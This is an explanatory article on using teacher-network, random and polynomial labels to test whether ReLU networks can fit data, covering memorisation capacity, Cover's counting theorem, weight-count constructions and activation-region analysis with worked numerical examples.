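# Teacher, random and polynomial labels as tests of whether a neural network can fit data

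## Fitting a dataset, and three ways to make the labels

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the output the network should give, and training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. Machine learning theorists have long studied whether a given network can achieve this match and how useful that match is, often using artificial examples. They draw the inputs at random and make the labels with a second neural network (a teacher), a polynomial, or a random number generator. The choice matters because a network can match the training labels perfectly whichever source they came from, yet be right about new inputs in only one of the three cases.

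### The network and its errors

Most of the theory concerns a small architecture, the two-layer ReLU network. Its input x is a list of d0 numbers. Between input and output sit d1 hidden units, and d1 is the network's width. Each unit multiplies the input by weights of its own, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result on if it is positive or passes on zero if it is negative. That last operation, max(0, s), is the "rectified linear unit" that gives the network its name. The output is a weighted sum of what the units pass on:

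f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to d1.

A network with one input and two hidden units, where w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, w₂ = 2, b₂ = −1, and the output weights are v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, computes f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). At x = −0.5 both units are off and the output is 0. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is on, and the output is 0.5. At x = 1 both units output 1, which cancel to give 0. The graph is flat up to x = 0, rises to a peak at x = 0.5 and then falls. With a single input, the graph of any network of this type is made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per hidden unit.

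The training set consists of n inputs xⱼ with labels yⱼ. The squared loss adds up the misses:

L = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

If the labels at −0.5, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0.5 and 0.2, the network above fits the first two exactly and misses the third by 0.2. Its loss on these examples, called the training error, is 0.02. When the labels are classes, such as "cat" and "dog", the training error is usually the fraction of examples the network misclassifies. A network interpolates the training set if its training error is exactly zero.

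Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a network to a dataset. It starts from random weights, computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate controls the size of each step.

Generalisation error is the expected error on new inputs from the same source. For labels that come from a teacher, *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) defines it as half the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, averaged over all inputs. The term is also used for the gap between test error and training error. The two are equal when the training error is zero.

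### Three recipes for labels

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) used all three label sources to study how often exact fits turn up among randomly chosen weights. For all three, each of the d0 input coordinates is an independent uniform draw from [−1, 1]. The experiments used d0 equal to 1, 2 and 5.

The polynomial labels are the values of a degree-2 polynomial at each input, with coefficients drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. With one input variable, the polynomial is a random parabola, a + bx + cx². A full quadratic in five variables has 21 coefficients.

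The teacher labels come from a network with the same architecture as the student. In both networks, the hidden weights and biases are drawn uniformly from the interval between −√(6/d0) and √(6/d0), a common method called uniform-He initialisation, and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. The teacher's weights then stay fixed, and its outputs on the training inputs become the labels.

Random labels need no rule at all. Each one is a uniform draw from [−1, 1], made without regard to the input.

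The three kinds of labels also differ in size. A random label never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the one-input parabola can reach 3, and a teacher's outputs tend to grow with its width. Size doesn't matter for the question Karhadkar and colleagues ask, because multiplying all hidden weights and biases by the same positive number multiplies the outputs by that number without changing which units are on. But it can affect gradient descent with a given learning rate, so a comparison of training runs across the three recipes should account for it.

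Artificial labels let the experimenter know some of the answers in advance. With photographs, nobody can write down the rule that links pixels to labels, so nobody can say beforehand whether the network can express it. Goldt and colleagues give a related reason. In practice it is very hard to tell when a model has more capacity than its data needs, but with a teacher of M hidden units and a student of K units, the excess is K − M, and the experimenter sets it. If the teacher is noiseless and has the student's architecture, a perfect fit must exist, because the teacher's weights are one. If the labels are random, no student can predict new ones better than a constant guess would. Labels from a parabola are an intermediate case. They follow a rule, but the graph of a finite ReLU network has only straight pieces, so the network can match the parabola at the training inputs but not along the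 whole curve. The experimenter can also vary n, d0 and d1 one at a time, which natural datasets seldom allow.

### Four questions in one

"Can the network fit the data?" sounds like a single question, but it runs together at least four.

- Existence: does any setting of the weights bring the training error to zero?
- Commonness: how large a share of the possible weight settings fit the data, or lie close to ones that do?
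- Training: does gradient descent, from a random start, arrive at a fit?
- Prediction: does the fit that it arrives at give correct outputs on new inputs?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next, and a network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Let the output weight be 1, so that f(x) = max(0, wx + b), and let the training set have two points, input 0.4 with label 0.4 and input 0.8 with label 0.8.

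The only fit is w = 1 and b = 0. Both labels are positive, so the unit has to be on for both inputs, and only one straight line passes through two points.

So the fit is a single point in the plane of all pairs (w, b), and its share of that plane is zero. The share is generally zero when labels are real numbers and the loss must be exactly zero, so Karhadkar and colleagues count activation regions instead. Within an activation region, all weight settings turn on the same hidden units for the same training inputs, and the researchers ask whether the region contains a fit. Here there are four regions: the unit is on for both inputs, for neither, only for 0.4, or only for 0.8. Only the first contains the fit. Under uniform-He initialisation, a random start lands in each of the first two regions 45% of the time and in each of the other two 5% of the time.

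What does gradient descent do from these starts? Where the unit is off for both inputs, the output is zero on both, no small change of w or b alters it, and the slope of the loss is zero. Training never moves, and the loss stays at 0.4. This is a bad local minimum: no small change improves matters, though a better setting exists further away. Starting in the favourable region is no guarantee either. From w = 0.5 and b = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 leads slowly to the fit. A learning rate of 1 overshoots from the same start. It takes (w, b) to (0.3, 0.1), then to (0.74, 0.74), then to (0.06, −0.428), where the unit is off for both inputs and training stops for good. Even a full map of where the fits lie would not have predicted this difference, because it comes from the training procedure. (Nor does rarity rule out success: the fit takes up no area at all, and the slower run still converges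 to it.)

Suppose training did succeed. All three recipes could have produced the labels 0.4 and 0.8. A one-unit teacher with w = 1 and b = 0 gives them, as does the parabola x² − 0.2x + 0.32, whose coefficients all lie in [−1, 1]. Two uniform draws could also land on these values or arbitrarily close to them. The student trains on the same data in each case and ends with the same weights and training error, but its generalisation error over [−1, 1] differs. The error is 0 against the teacher and about 0.18 against the parabola, mostly from negative inputs, where the student outputs zero and the parabola rises to 1.52. It is 0.25 against fresh random labels, which is worse than the 0.17 of a network that always outputs zero.

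### Where the tests come from

Random labels have a long history in statistics. Suppose a trial randomly assigns treatment A to five people and treatment B to five others, and the A group does better. A statistician can relabel the results in all 252 ways of choosing five people out of ten, compute the difference between the groups each time, and count how many differences are as large as the real one. If very few are, chance is a poor explanation. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term “randomization test”*, traces the idea to R. A. Fisher and to Eden and Yates in the 1930s, and the name to a 1937 paper by E. S. Pearson. Fisher's credit is disputed; a footnote in *What is a randomization test?* (2022) reports an argument that he did not have the randomisation model in mind in the chapter that people usually cite.

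Statisticians also disagree about what to call these tests. In 1953 Box and Andersen proposed "permutation test" as the general term for tests that rearrange the observations, whether or not the data came from a randomised experiment. Kempthorne and Doerfler in 1969, and several statisticians after them, wanted to reserve "randomisation test" for randomised experiments and call the other tests permutation tests. By that stricter usage, most of the tests machine learning has borrowed are permutation tests or related to them.

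*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) examined a test, already widely used in computational biology, that shuffles the class labels to estimate how well a classifier would score if the classes had no connection with the inputs. The score on the real labels counts as evidence of structure only if it beats the scores on shuffled labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) also used random labels, but to see whether networks could fit them rather than to set a baseline for the score on real data. Large image networks trained on random labels reached zero or near-zero training error, while their test error stayed at chance.

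Physicists took a different approach to artificial labels and began with a simpler network, the perceptron. It has no hidden units and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of N inputs. In 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner asked what fraction of all possible weight settings would store a given number of random patterns. With labels of ±1, only the sign of the sum must be correct, so the weight settings that fit occupy a nonzero volume, which she could calculate with methods developed for disordered magnets. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, re-derived her result by another method and stressed that the calculation is independent of any learning algorithm. When the weights can take any real values, up to a fixed overall length, the best possible perceptron can store at most 2N random patterns with N weights, in the limit of large N.

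Random patterns leave nothing to predict, and physicists soon turned to examples generated by a rule. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) replaced the random assignment with a reference perceptron whose noisy outputs served as the examples. This perceptron acted as a teacher, though it was not called one. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), both random and teacher labels already appeared in work that Gardner and Bernard Derrida published in 1989. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) then distinguished realisable targets, which the student's architecture can reproduce perfectly, from unrealisable ones. It also found that the number of examples needed for a given improvement in generalisation error should generally grow in proportion to the number of weights.

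A perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 shows how much the choice between random and teacher labels matters. *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) analyses very large perceptrons of this kind, changing only the labels and keeping the inputs and the fitting condition the same. With random labels, fits exist up to about 0.833 examples per weight and then abruptly disappear. With teacher labels, a fit exists for a training set of any size, because the teacher's own weights fit the data. However, up to about 1.245 examples per weight, exponentially many other weight settings fit equally well, and a typical one gives wrong labels to some new inputs. Past that point, the generalisation error of a typical fit drops abruptly to zero.

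Much of this work concerns existence, commonness and prediction, and less of it concerns training. *Neural networks* (2023), a later survey from within the field, notes that the field's results on the dynamics of learning were mostly confined to the online setting, where each example appears only once. This seriously limits their relevance to interpolation, since fitting a finite training set normally takes many passes over it.

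The physics work had almost no influence on machine learning at the time, and by the late 1990s it had largely stopped. Interest returned with large networks that fit their training data exactly and still predict well. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) linked Gardner's storage capacity to Rademacher complexity, which learning theorists use to measure how well a class of functions can match random ±1 labels on a given set of inputs. It also showed that students learning from a teacher had far lower error than the bound this measure gives. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, put teacher and random labels into one training set, so that the network must recover the teacher's rule and store random exceptions to it.

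## Whether some setting of the weights fits any labels

Theorists often set training aside and ask only whether some setting of the weights gives the required outputs, since no training procedure can find a fit that doesn't exist. If the labels come from a teacher with the student's architecture, the teacher's own weights are such a setting. With random labels, no such setting is known in advance, so theorists usually prove the stronger result that the network can fit every possible labelling of its inputs.

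### A finite set of inputs

Zhang and colleagues define finite-sample expressivity as an architecture's ability to represent any function on a sample of size n. An architecture can do this if, for any n distinct inputs and any real labels for them, some setting of the weights outputs exactly those labels. The weights, but not the architecture, may depend on the inputs and labels. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) call the largest n for which a single-output network has this property its memorisation capacity.

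Universal approximation is an older property that sounds similar but concerns a whole domain. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, a large enough network can approximate the function to within that tolerance everywhere on the region. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, point out that polynomials and splines can do this too, so it can hardly be the main reason networks work well. For a network of fixed size, neither property implies the other. For example, fitting ten points exactly does not limit the error between them.

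The VC dimension, a standard measure in learning theory, is the largest n for which the network can produce all 2ⁿ two-class labellings of at least one set of n inputs. Memorisation capacity is the largest n for which it can do so for every set of n inputs. Memorisation capacity therefore can never exceed the VC dimension, and any upper limit on the VC dimension also limits memorisation. For example, a classifier that divides the plane with a straight line can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, and its VC dimension is 3. But if three points lie in a row, no line can put the middle one on one side and the outer two on the other, so the classifier's memorisation capacity is only 2.

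### A construction with 2n + d0 weights

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d0 weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs. The proof is short, and it amounts to a recipe for the weights. All hidden units share one direction a in the input space and differ only in their thresholds:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, a·x − tⱼ), with j running from 1 to n.

The direction has d0 coordinates, and there are n thresholds tⱼ and n output weights vⱼ, which makes 2n + d0 numbers in all.

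We can choose a vector a so that a·x is different for each of the n distinct inputs. Two inputs share a value only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them, and a finite number of pairs can't rule out every direction. We sort these values as z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ and put one threshold before each, so that t₁ < z₁ < t₂ < z₂ < … < tₙ < zₙ. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and each further point activates one more. Each label therefore gives an equation with one new unknown, the output weight of the newly activated unit. The coefficient of that weight, zⱼ − tⱼ, is positive, so we can solve for the output weights in order.

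With inputs 1, 2, 3 and thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, the equations are:

- 0.5 v₁ = y₁
- 1.5 v₁ + 0.5 v₂ = y₂
- 2.5 v₁ + 1.5 v₂ + 0.5 v₃ = y₃

If the labels are 1, 4 and 9, the squares of the inputs, then v₁ = 2. The next equation becomes 3 + 0.5 v₂ = 4, so v₂ = 2, and the last becomes 5 + 3 + 0.5 v₃ = 9, so v₃ = 2. For the labels 1, −1 and 1, v₁ is again 2, but 3 + 0.5 v₂ = −1 gives v₂ = −8, and 5 − 12 + 0.5 v₃ = 1 gives v₃ = 16.

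Both fits are exact, but the irregular labels require larger weights. Each unit stays on for all later points, so the next unit has to cancel its slope before it can turn the graph the other way. With inputs 1 to 10 and thresholds placed in the same way, every output weight for the squares is still 2, while the tenth weight for the alternating labels is −72. Some of this growth is due to where the thresholds are. With thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 instead, the weights are 1, 2, 2 for the squares and 1, −3, 4 for the alternating labels, and further alternating labels never require a weight above 4 in absolute value.

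Zhang and colleagues suggest bounding the weights using the smallest eigenvalue of the triangular matrix, which equals the smallest gap zⱼ − tⱼ. The worked example suggests that this eigenvalue alone is not enough. All the eigenvalues there are 0.5. If the matrix were symmetric, the vector of output weights would be at most twice as long as the vector of labels, or about 3.5 for the labels 1, −1, 1, but its actual length is 18.

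The count 2n + d0 also includes the shared direction only once. An ordinary two-layer network with n hidden units has a separate direction for each unit, so it has n(d0 + 2) weights and biases. Zhang and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, cropped to 2,352 numbers each. For these images, the construction needs 102,352 weights and biases, and the ordinary network has about 118 million. The construction can also exchange width for depth by cutting the line into k stretches, having each layer handle the points in one stretch, and adding a few units that select the right layer's output. The width then falls to the order of n/k, and the number of weights stays of the order of n + d0.

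### Every labelling, or most labellings

Finite-sample expressivity requires that, for every possible labelling of a dataset, some setting of the weights fits it. Random labels are rarely the hardest to fit, so a network may fit almost all labellings and still fail on a few. For a linear classifier with two classes, we can count exactly how many labellings it cannot fit.

Let the classifier have d0 weights and no bias, so that its boundary is a flat surface through the origin. (A bias would count as one more weight.) Assume that the inputs are in general position, which here means that any d0 of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number C(n, d0) of labellings that the classifier can fit by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of n points that it can fit, and add a new point. If one of the separating surfaces passes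 through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible. If none does, only one label is. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the first case covers C(n, d0 − 1) labellings. Hence

C(n + 1, d0) = C(n, d0) + C(n, d0 − 1),

and repeated use of this rule leads to

C(n, d0) = 2 · [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d0−1)].

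With two weights and four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. Rotating the boundary, which is a line through the origin, gives the same count. In a full turn, the line crosses each of the four points twice and changes one label each time, so it passes through eight labellings.

Half of all labellings is what the formula gives whenever n = 2d0, because the sum then contains exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. Below that number of points the share is higher, and above it lower. The change becomes abrupt as the number of weights grows:

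| Weights | 1.5 points per weight | 2 points per weight | 2.5 points per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.998% | 50% | 0.07% |

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, concluded that a linear threshold unit has a natural capacity of two random patterns per weight, which agreed with earlier experiments. He also found that if points are labelled at random, one after another, until a unit with d0 weights can no longer fit them, the largest number it could fit has the same distribution as the number of tosses of a fair coin needed to get d0 heads. The average is 2d0. Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind the count to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Schläfli, who generalised them. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems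 of Linear Inequalities*, extended the result to curved boundaries. Any family of surfaces with d degrees of freedom has a capacity of 2d patterns, provided that its equation is linear in its coefficients.

This agrees with Gardner's limit for large perceptrons, which she reached by measuring the weight settings that fit instead of counting labellings. Cover's count is exact at every size but needs weights that can take any real value, while Gardner's approach also works for weights restricted to ±1. Her methods were not mathematically rigorous, but *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) credits Michel Talagrand with later rigorous derivations for weights on a sphere and weights of ±1. Researchers still study similar thresholds. A linear associative memory is a d-by-d matrix of weights that links each stored input to its answer, and the largest number of links it can hold, p, is such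 that p log p grows at the same rate as d². *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) extends this result to matrices of limited rank.

Testing random labels may not distinguish a network that fits every labelling from one that fits only most of them. A perceptron with 100 weights fits every labelling of 100 points in general position. At 150 points it fails on about one labelling in 56,000, so a researcher who tried a thousand random labellings would probably never see a failure.

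This gap depends on having only two classes. If the labels are real numbers, such as uniform draws from [−1, 1], counting dimensions rules out most of it. For fixed inputs, the lists of n outputs that a network can produce by varying its p weights form a set of at most p dimensions in the n-dimensional space of all lists. If p is smaller than n, a random list of labels has probability zero of being in that set, so the network can't be expected to fit it exactly. For example, the linear unit can fit 2d0 random classes but only d0 random real numbers.

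### About one weight per label

Eric Baum showed in 1988 that n/d0 hidden threshold units, rounded up, are enough to fit any two-class labels on n points in general position. A threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1. Roughly, the argument is to take d0 points from the smaller class and pass a flat surface through them. Because the points are in general position, no other data point lies on this surface, so a thin slab around it contains only those d0 points, and two threshold units can mark out the slab. The smaller class has at most n/2 points, so about n/(2d0) slabs cover it, with two units each. In *Network size and size of the weights in memorization* (2020), Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues observed that four times as many ReLU units can fit arbitrary real labels. They also showed that the weights in these constructions are far larger than they need to be.

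For 1,000 points with 100 coordinates each, that makes 40 ReLU units and 4,080 weights and biases. One weight per unit is redundant, since doubling a unit's hidden weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Allowing for this, the dimension count shows that random real labels need at least 10 units. The smallest number of units that suffices is therefore between 10 and 40.

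This depends heavily on the points being in general position. If the same 1,000 points lie on a straight line and their labels alternate between 1 and −1, the network's graph along the line must change direction at least 998 times. Each hidden unit contributes at most one bend, so forty units are too few. Yun and colleagues used an argument of this type to prove that a two-layer ReLU network can't fit every dataset of n points if its width is below n − 2. Since n units are always enough, the worst case for two layers is almost completely settled.

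A second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed in the worst case. Yun and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of about 2√n ReLU units each can fit any real labels in [−1, 1] on any n distinct inputs. They choose the weights so that each data point switches on its own combination of units. Two layers of 200 units are enough for 10,000 points, but two layers of 70 can't fit every dataset of that size, by the paper's lower bound. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could fit about a million images in a thousand classes, which is the size of ImageNet. The number of weights falls much less than the number of units, because two adjacent layers of 2√n units have 4n connections between them, which keeps the total proportional to n.

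### Fewer weights than labels

In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) built a ReLU network only 12 units wide that fits n points with roughly √n weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assumed that the labels are classes and that the inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. This number of weights is close to the minimum, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with p weights is at most on the order of p², so fitting n points takes at least about √n weights.

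The construction packs many labels into one weight. The first stage projects the inputs to a line and stretches it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so that each point has its own whole-number part. The construction then divides the points into about √n groups of about √n points each. For each group, the network stores two very long whole numbers, one made by joining the positions of the group's points and the other by joining their labels. Suppose a group has points at 12, 37 and 58 with labels 4, 1 and 7. In decimal notation the two numbers would be 123758 and 417 (the real construction uses binary digits). When an input lands at 37, the network extracts 12 from the first number and finds no match, extracts 37 and finds one, and outputs the second digit of 417, which is 1.

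This saving requires a deep network. The network extracts the digits one after another, so it has roughly √n layers. When Vardi and colleagues capped the depth at about L layers, the number of weights they needed rose to about n/L. With a fixed number of layers, the number of weights is therefore again proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors.

The weights also have to be extremely precise. There are 2ⁿ two-class labellings of n points, and a network with p weights of B bits each has at most 2^(pB) settings, so pB must be at least n for the network to fit every labelling. For a million points, a thousand weights would need at least a thousand bits each, and ordinary 32-bit weights would have to number at least 31,250. The construction uses fewer weights, but the total information in them stays about the same.

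The required network size also depends on δ, the smallest distance between two inputs, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so moderately close points add little to it. Some condition on distance is unavoidable, because Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network which can fit every set of n points, however close together, must have a number of weights proportional to n. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cite a recent stronger result that the linear requirement holds even with two classes if points may be exponentially close in n. It also holds for arbitrary real labels at any distance, in agreement with the dimension count above, and the √n method can fit such labels only to within a chosen tolerance.

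Yang and Yang themselves worked out how width W and depth L can replace each other. For points in a fixed number of dimensions, they constructed networks of adjustable shape with

W² L² log W at most of the order of n · (log(1/δ) + log C),

where C is the number of classes. If δ shrinks no faster than a power of n and C grows no faster than one, W · L has to be about √n, up to logarithmic factors, and their lower bounds show that this is close to the best possible. The number of weights is about W² L, so the shape matters a great deal. For a million points, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a network 1,000 units wide and one layer deep would have a million weights, while one 10 units wide and 100 layers deep would have 10,000.

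### Bounds for a particular dataset

All of these bounds grow with n, because they have to cover the most awkward labels. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2023), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, start from a given two-class dataset and ask how large a network that dataset needs. They cover each class with balls centred on some of its own points. A ball may be large if its centre is far from the other class, but must be small near the boundary. Let M⁻ and M⁺ be the numbers of balls for the two classes. Their randomised algorithm then builds, with high probability and in polynomial time, a network with two hidden layers of threshold units that fits the data. The number of units is of the order of

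M⁻ + (R/δ) · log(2 M⁻ M⁺) + R ω,

where R is the radius of the whole dataset, δ is now the smallest distance between centres from different classes, and ω measures how spread out the contents of the balls are. The number of points n doesn't appear. Adding more points inside the existing balls may leave the bound almost unchanged, and the existence result even extends to infinite sets.

This bound depends heavily on the source of the labels. If a smooth rule divides the inputs into two classes, a few large balls can cover most of each class. If the labels are random, near neighbours often belong to different classes, and many points need their own ball. If every point does, the bound is slightly worse than proportional to n, which is no improvement on Baum's result. So this approach can explain why a small network fits structured labels, but it is little help in explaining how one fits random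 labels.

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Some are translation-invariant by design, meaning that the output stays the same if an image shifts sideways and wraps around the edge. Such a network can't give an image and its shifted copy different labels, however many weights it has, so strictly it lacks finite-sample expressivity even for two inputs. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) instead treat all shifted copies of an image as one object and cover the classes with balls that respect the shifts. Their bound is again independent of n. As a test, they added three horizontally shifted copies of every image to MNIST (handwritten digits) and to CIFAR-10. A fully connected network built by the same method then needed 3.98 and 3.92 times as many units in its second layer as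 the convolutional network needed filters, close to the expected factor of 4. On the original images, which are already centred, the convolutional networks mostly lost this advantage and used more weights in total.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how hard each dataset is to fit. The algorithm fitted about 90% of the images in MNIST, and about 40% in CIFAR-10, before each additional image required its own unit.

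### What an experiment with random outputs adds

Training a network on random labels is still useful because these theorems leave gaps. In the earlier example, random real labels require at least 10 units and 40 suffice, but the theorems don't settle whether 20 are enough. A successful run with 20 units would show that a fit exists for that dataset, up to the precision of the computer. Repeated draws of random labels also estimate the share of labellings that a network can fit. Cover could calculate this share for a linear classifier, but it is unknown for most networks with hidden units. These draws can't establish that the network fits every labelling, as the perceptron with its one failure in 56,000 illustrates. Finally, a successful run shows that training can reach a fit. Vardi and colleagues built their networks by hand and left open whether gradient descent can find fits with far fewer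 weights than labels.

A failed run is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and it matched 99.34% of the labels by the end of training. For images in general position, the construction of Bubeck and colleagues would need only 88 units to fit them all. Real images meet that condition only approximately, but the network had almost six times as many units as the construction needs, so the remaining 0.66% is most likely due to the training run rather than the architecture.

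Zhang and colleagues' results for a small version of AlexNet, a convolutional image network, show without a theorem that training can miss a fit that some setting of the weights provides. The network reached 99.82% accuracy on random labels with ordinary training, but failed to converge with weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Both runs used the same architecture and had the same weight settings available, so the fit found in the first run was also available in the second. The penalty may have prevented the fit because irregular labels need large weights, as they did in the three-point example. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their other networks still fitted random labels with weight decay. The amount of random data that a network fits under a stated procedure is its trained capacity, which can be much lower than the architecture allows.

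For a single linear threshold unit, a computer can determine whether any weights fit the labels, because deciding whether a flat surface separates two finite sets of points is a linear programming problem. The perceptron's standard training rule also finds a separating surface in a finite number of steps if one exists. Gradient descent on a network with hidden units has no comparable guarantee, so its failure to find a fit does not prove that none exists. Proving that requires an argument about the architecture, such as a count of its weights, bends or bits.

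## How common exact fits are among weight settings

A researcher who builds a fit by hand can choose each unit's weights to suit the data. Training starts from random weights, so it matters whether fits are rare or most weight settings have one nearby. Karhadkar and colleagues estimated what share of activation regions contain a fit, using polynomial, teacher and random labels in turn.

### Activation regions and the Jacobian

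With a single input variable, a hidden unit switches at one threshold, so it is on for all training points on one side and off for the rest. With three points, there are therefore six patterns, in which the unit is on for none, all, the first, the first two, the last, or the last two. In general, n points allow 2n patterns per unit, so a network with d1 units has (2n)^d1 regions. Ten points and 20 units give about 10²⁶ regions. With more input variables and points in general position, the number of patterns per unit is Cover's count of the labellings that a linear classifier can fit, with the bias counted as one more weight. For ten points, this gives 92 patterns in two dimensions and 764 in five, out of 1,024 possible on/off combinations.

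No unit switches within a region, so the network's outputs depend linearly on the hidden weights and biases if the output weights stay fixed. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight, with one row per training example and one column per weight. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most n. When the rank is n, small weight changes can move the n outputs in any combination of directions.

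If J has rank n throughout a region, there is no bad local minimum in the region's interior. To prove this, let r be the list of the n errors, f(xⱼ) − yⱼ.

- By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr.
- At a critical point, where the loss is differentiable and its gradient is zero, Jᵀr = 0.
- If J has rank n, the n columns of Jᵀ are linearly independent, so r = 0 and the loss is zero.

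*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) extends this argument to many other typical losses.

The earlier one-unit network, with inputs 0.4 and 0.8 and labels equal to the inputs, is a simple case. Where the unit is on for both inputs, the rows of J are (0.4, 1) and (0.8, 1), which are independent, so the rank is 2 and the region has no bad minimum. Where the unit is on only for 0.8, the first row is (0, 0) and the rank is 1. This region has bad minima, such as w = 3 and b = −1.6, where the outputs are 0 and 0.8 and no small change to w or b can lower the loss of 0.08.

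J depends on the inputs, the activation pattern and the output weights, but not on the labels. Its rank is therefore the same for polynomial, teacher and random labels when the inputs and weights are the same. A rank test can find regions without bad minima, but it can't show that one kind of label is easier to fit than another.

Full rank also does not guarantee that a region contains a fit. In the region where the one unit is on for both inputs, its two outputs can be any pair of positive numbers. The region therefore contains a fit for the labels 0.4 and 0.8, but not for 0.4 and −0.8. With the second pair, the loss keeps falling towards the edge of the region, so the region has no bad minimum either. In general, a region's possible outputs form a cone in the n-dimensional space of all outputs. Full rank means that the cone has all n dimensions, and the region contains a fit if the list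 of labels lies inside the cone.

### How often the rank is full

Karhadkar and colleagues proved that J has full rank for almost every dataset and for all but a fraction ε of activation patterns if the width d1 is at least n/d0 and at least a constant times log(n/(ε·d0)). The first condition means that the network has at least one hidden weight per label (d0·d1 ≥ n).

In the proof, a coin toss decides whether each unit is on or off for each example. The examples are then split into at most d0 groups of at most d1 examples each. Within a group, the on-off patterns form a random table of zeros and ones, and by a theorem of Bourgain, Vu and Wood, its columns are exponentially unlikely to be linearly dependent. If each group's inputs lie on their own coordinate axis, rows of J from different groups involve different weights, so J has full rank. Some determinant is then nonzero for this dataset,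 and because it is a polynomial in the inputs, it is nonzero for almost all datasets.

However, this count includes patterns that no weights can produce. For ten points in the plane and units without biases, only 20 of the 1,024 patterns per unit can occur. With five units, only about three in a billion of the combined patterns can occur, so an exception covering 1% of all patterns could include every one of them. The theorem is therefore conclusive only if the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are examples, because every pattern can then occur.

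For lower dimensions, Karhadkar and colleagues computed the rank directly, in 100 trials per setting. They drew Gaussian inputs and random weights, so they tested only patterns that occur. The width needed for full rank grew in proportion to n, and more slowly when d0 was larger. When d0 grew along with n, the required width stayed constant. These results agree with the n/d0 rule.

### The test that depends on the labels

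To find out whether regions contain fits, the researchers drew a random network the same way they drew the teachers. They recorded which units were on for which inputs, then searched the region with that on/off pattern for the hidden weights and biases with the lowest loss. This search is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. Each inequality keeps one unit on or off for one input. With one input variable, ten examples and 20 units, the program has 40 unknowns and 200 inequalities.

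The program is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. If a solver finds that the minimum loss is above zero by more than rounding error, the region contains no exact fit.

Karhadkar and colleagues recorded the percentage of sampled regions that contained a zero-loss solution. They sampled 140 regions for each combination of n and d1 when d0 was 1, and 100 when d0 was 2 or 5. They say they drew a new dataset for every trial, but their captions describe one set of labels for each combination of n and d1. If the captions are right, each percentage reflects a single parabola, teacher network or random draw of labels, and small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

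They also prove a theorem for one input variable. If at least 2n·log(2n/ε) units have positive output weights and at least that many have negative ones, then all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a fit, whatever the labels, counting only patterns that can occur. The fits in such a region form a flat set with n fewer dimensions than the space of hidden weights and biases.

The proof uses a coupon-collector argument. In a region chosen uniformly at random, each unit's pattern is an independent draw from 2n possibilities. The proof requires n of these patterns (on for all points, on from the second point onwards, on from the third, and so on), each with both a positive and a negative output weight. Collecting all 2n combinations of pattern and sign takes many more than 2n units, because the last few are slow to turn up. With m units of each sign, the chance that a particular combination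 is missing is (1 − 1/(2n))^m, which is at most e^(−m/(2n)). The chance that any combination is missing is therefore at most 2n·e^(−m/(2n)), which is no more than ε once m reaches 2n·log(2n/ε).

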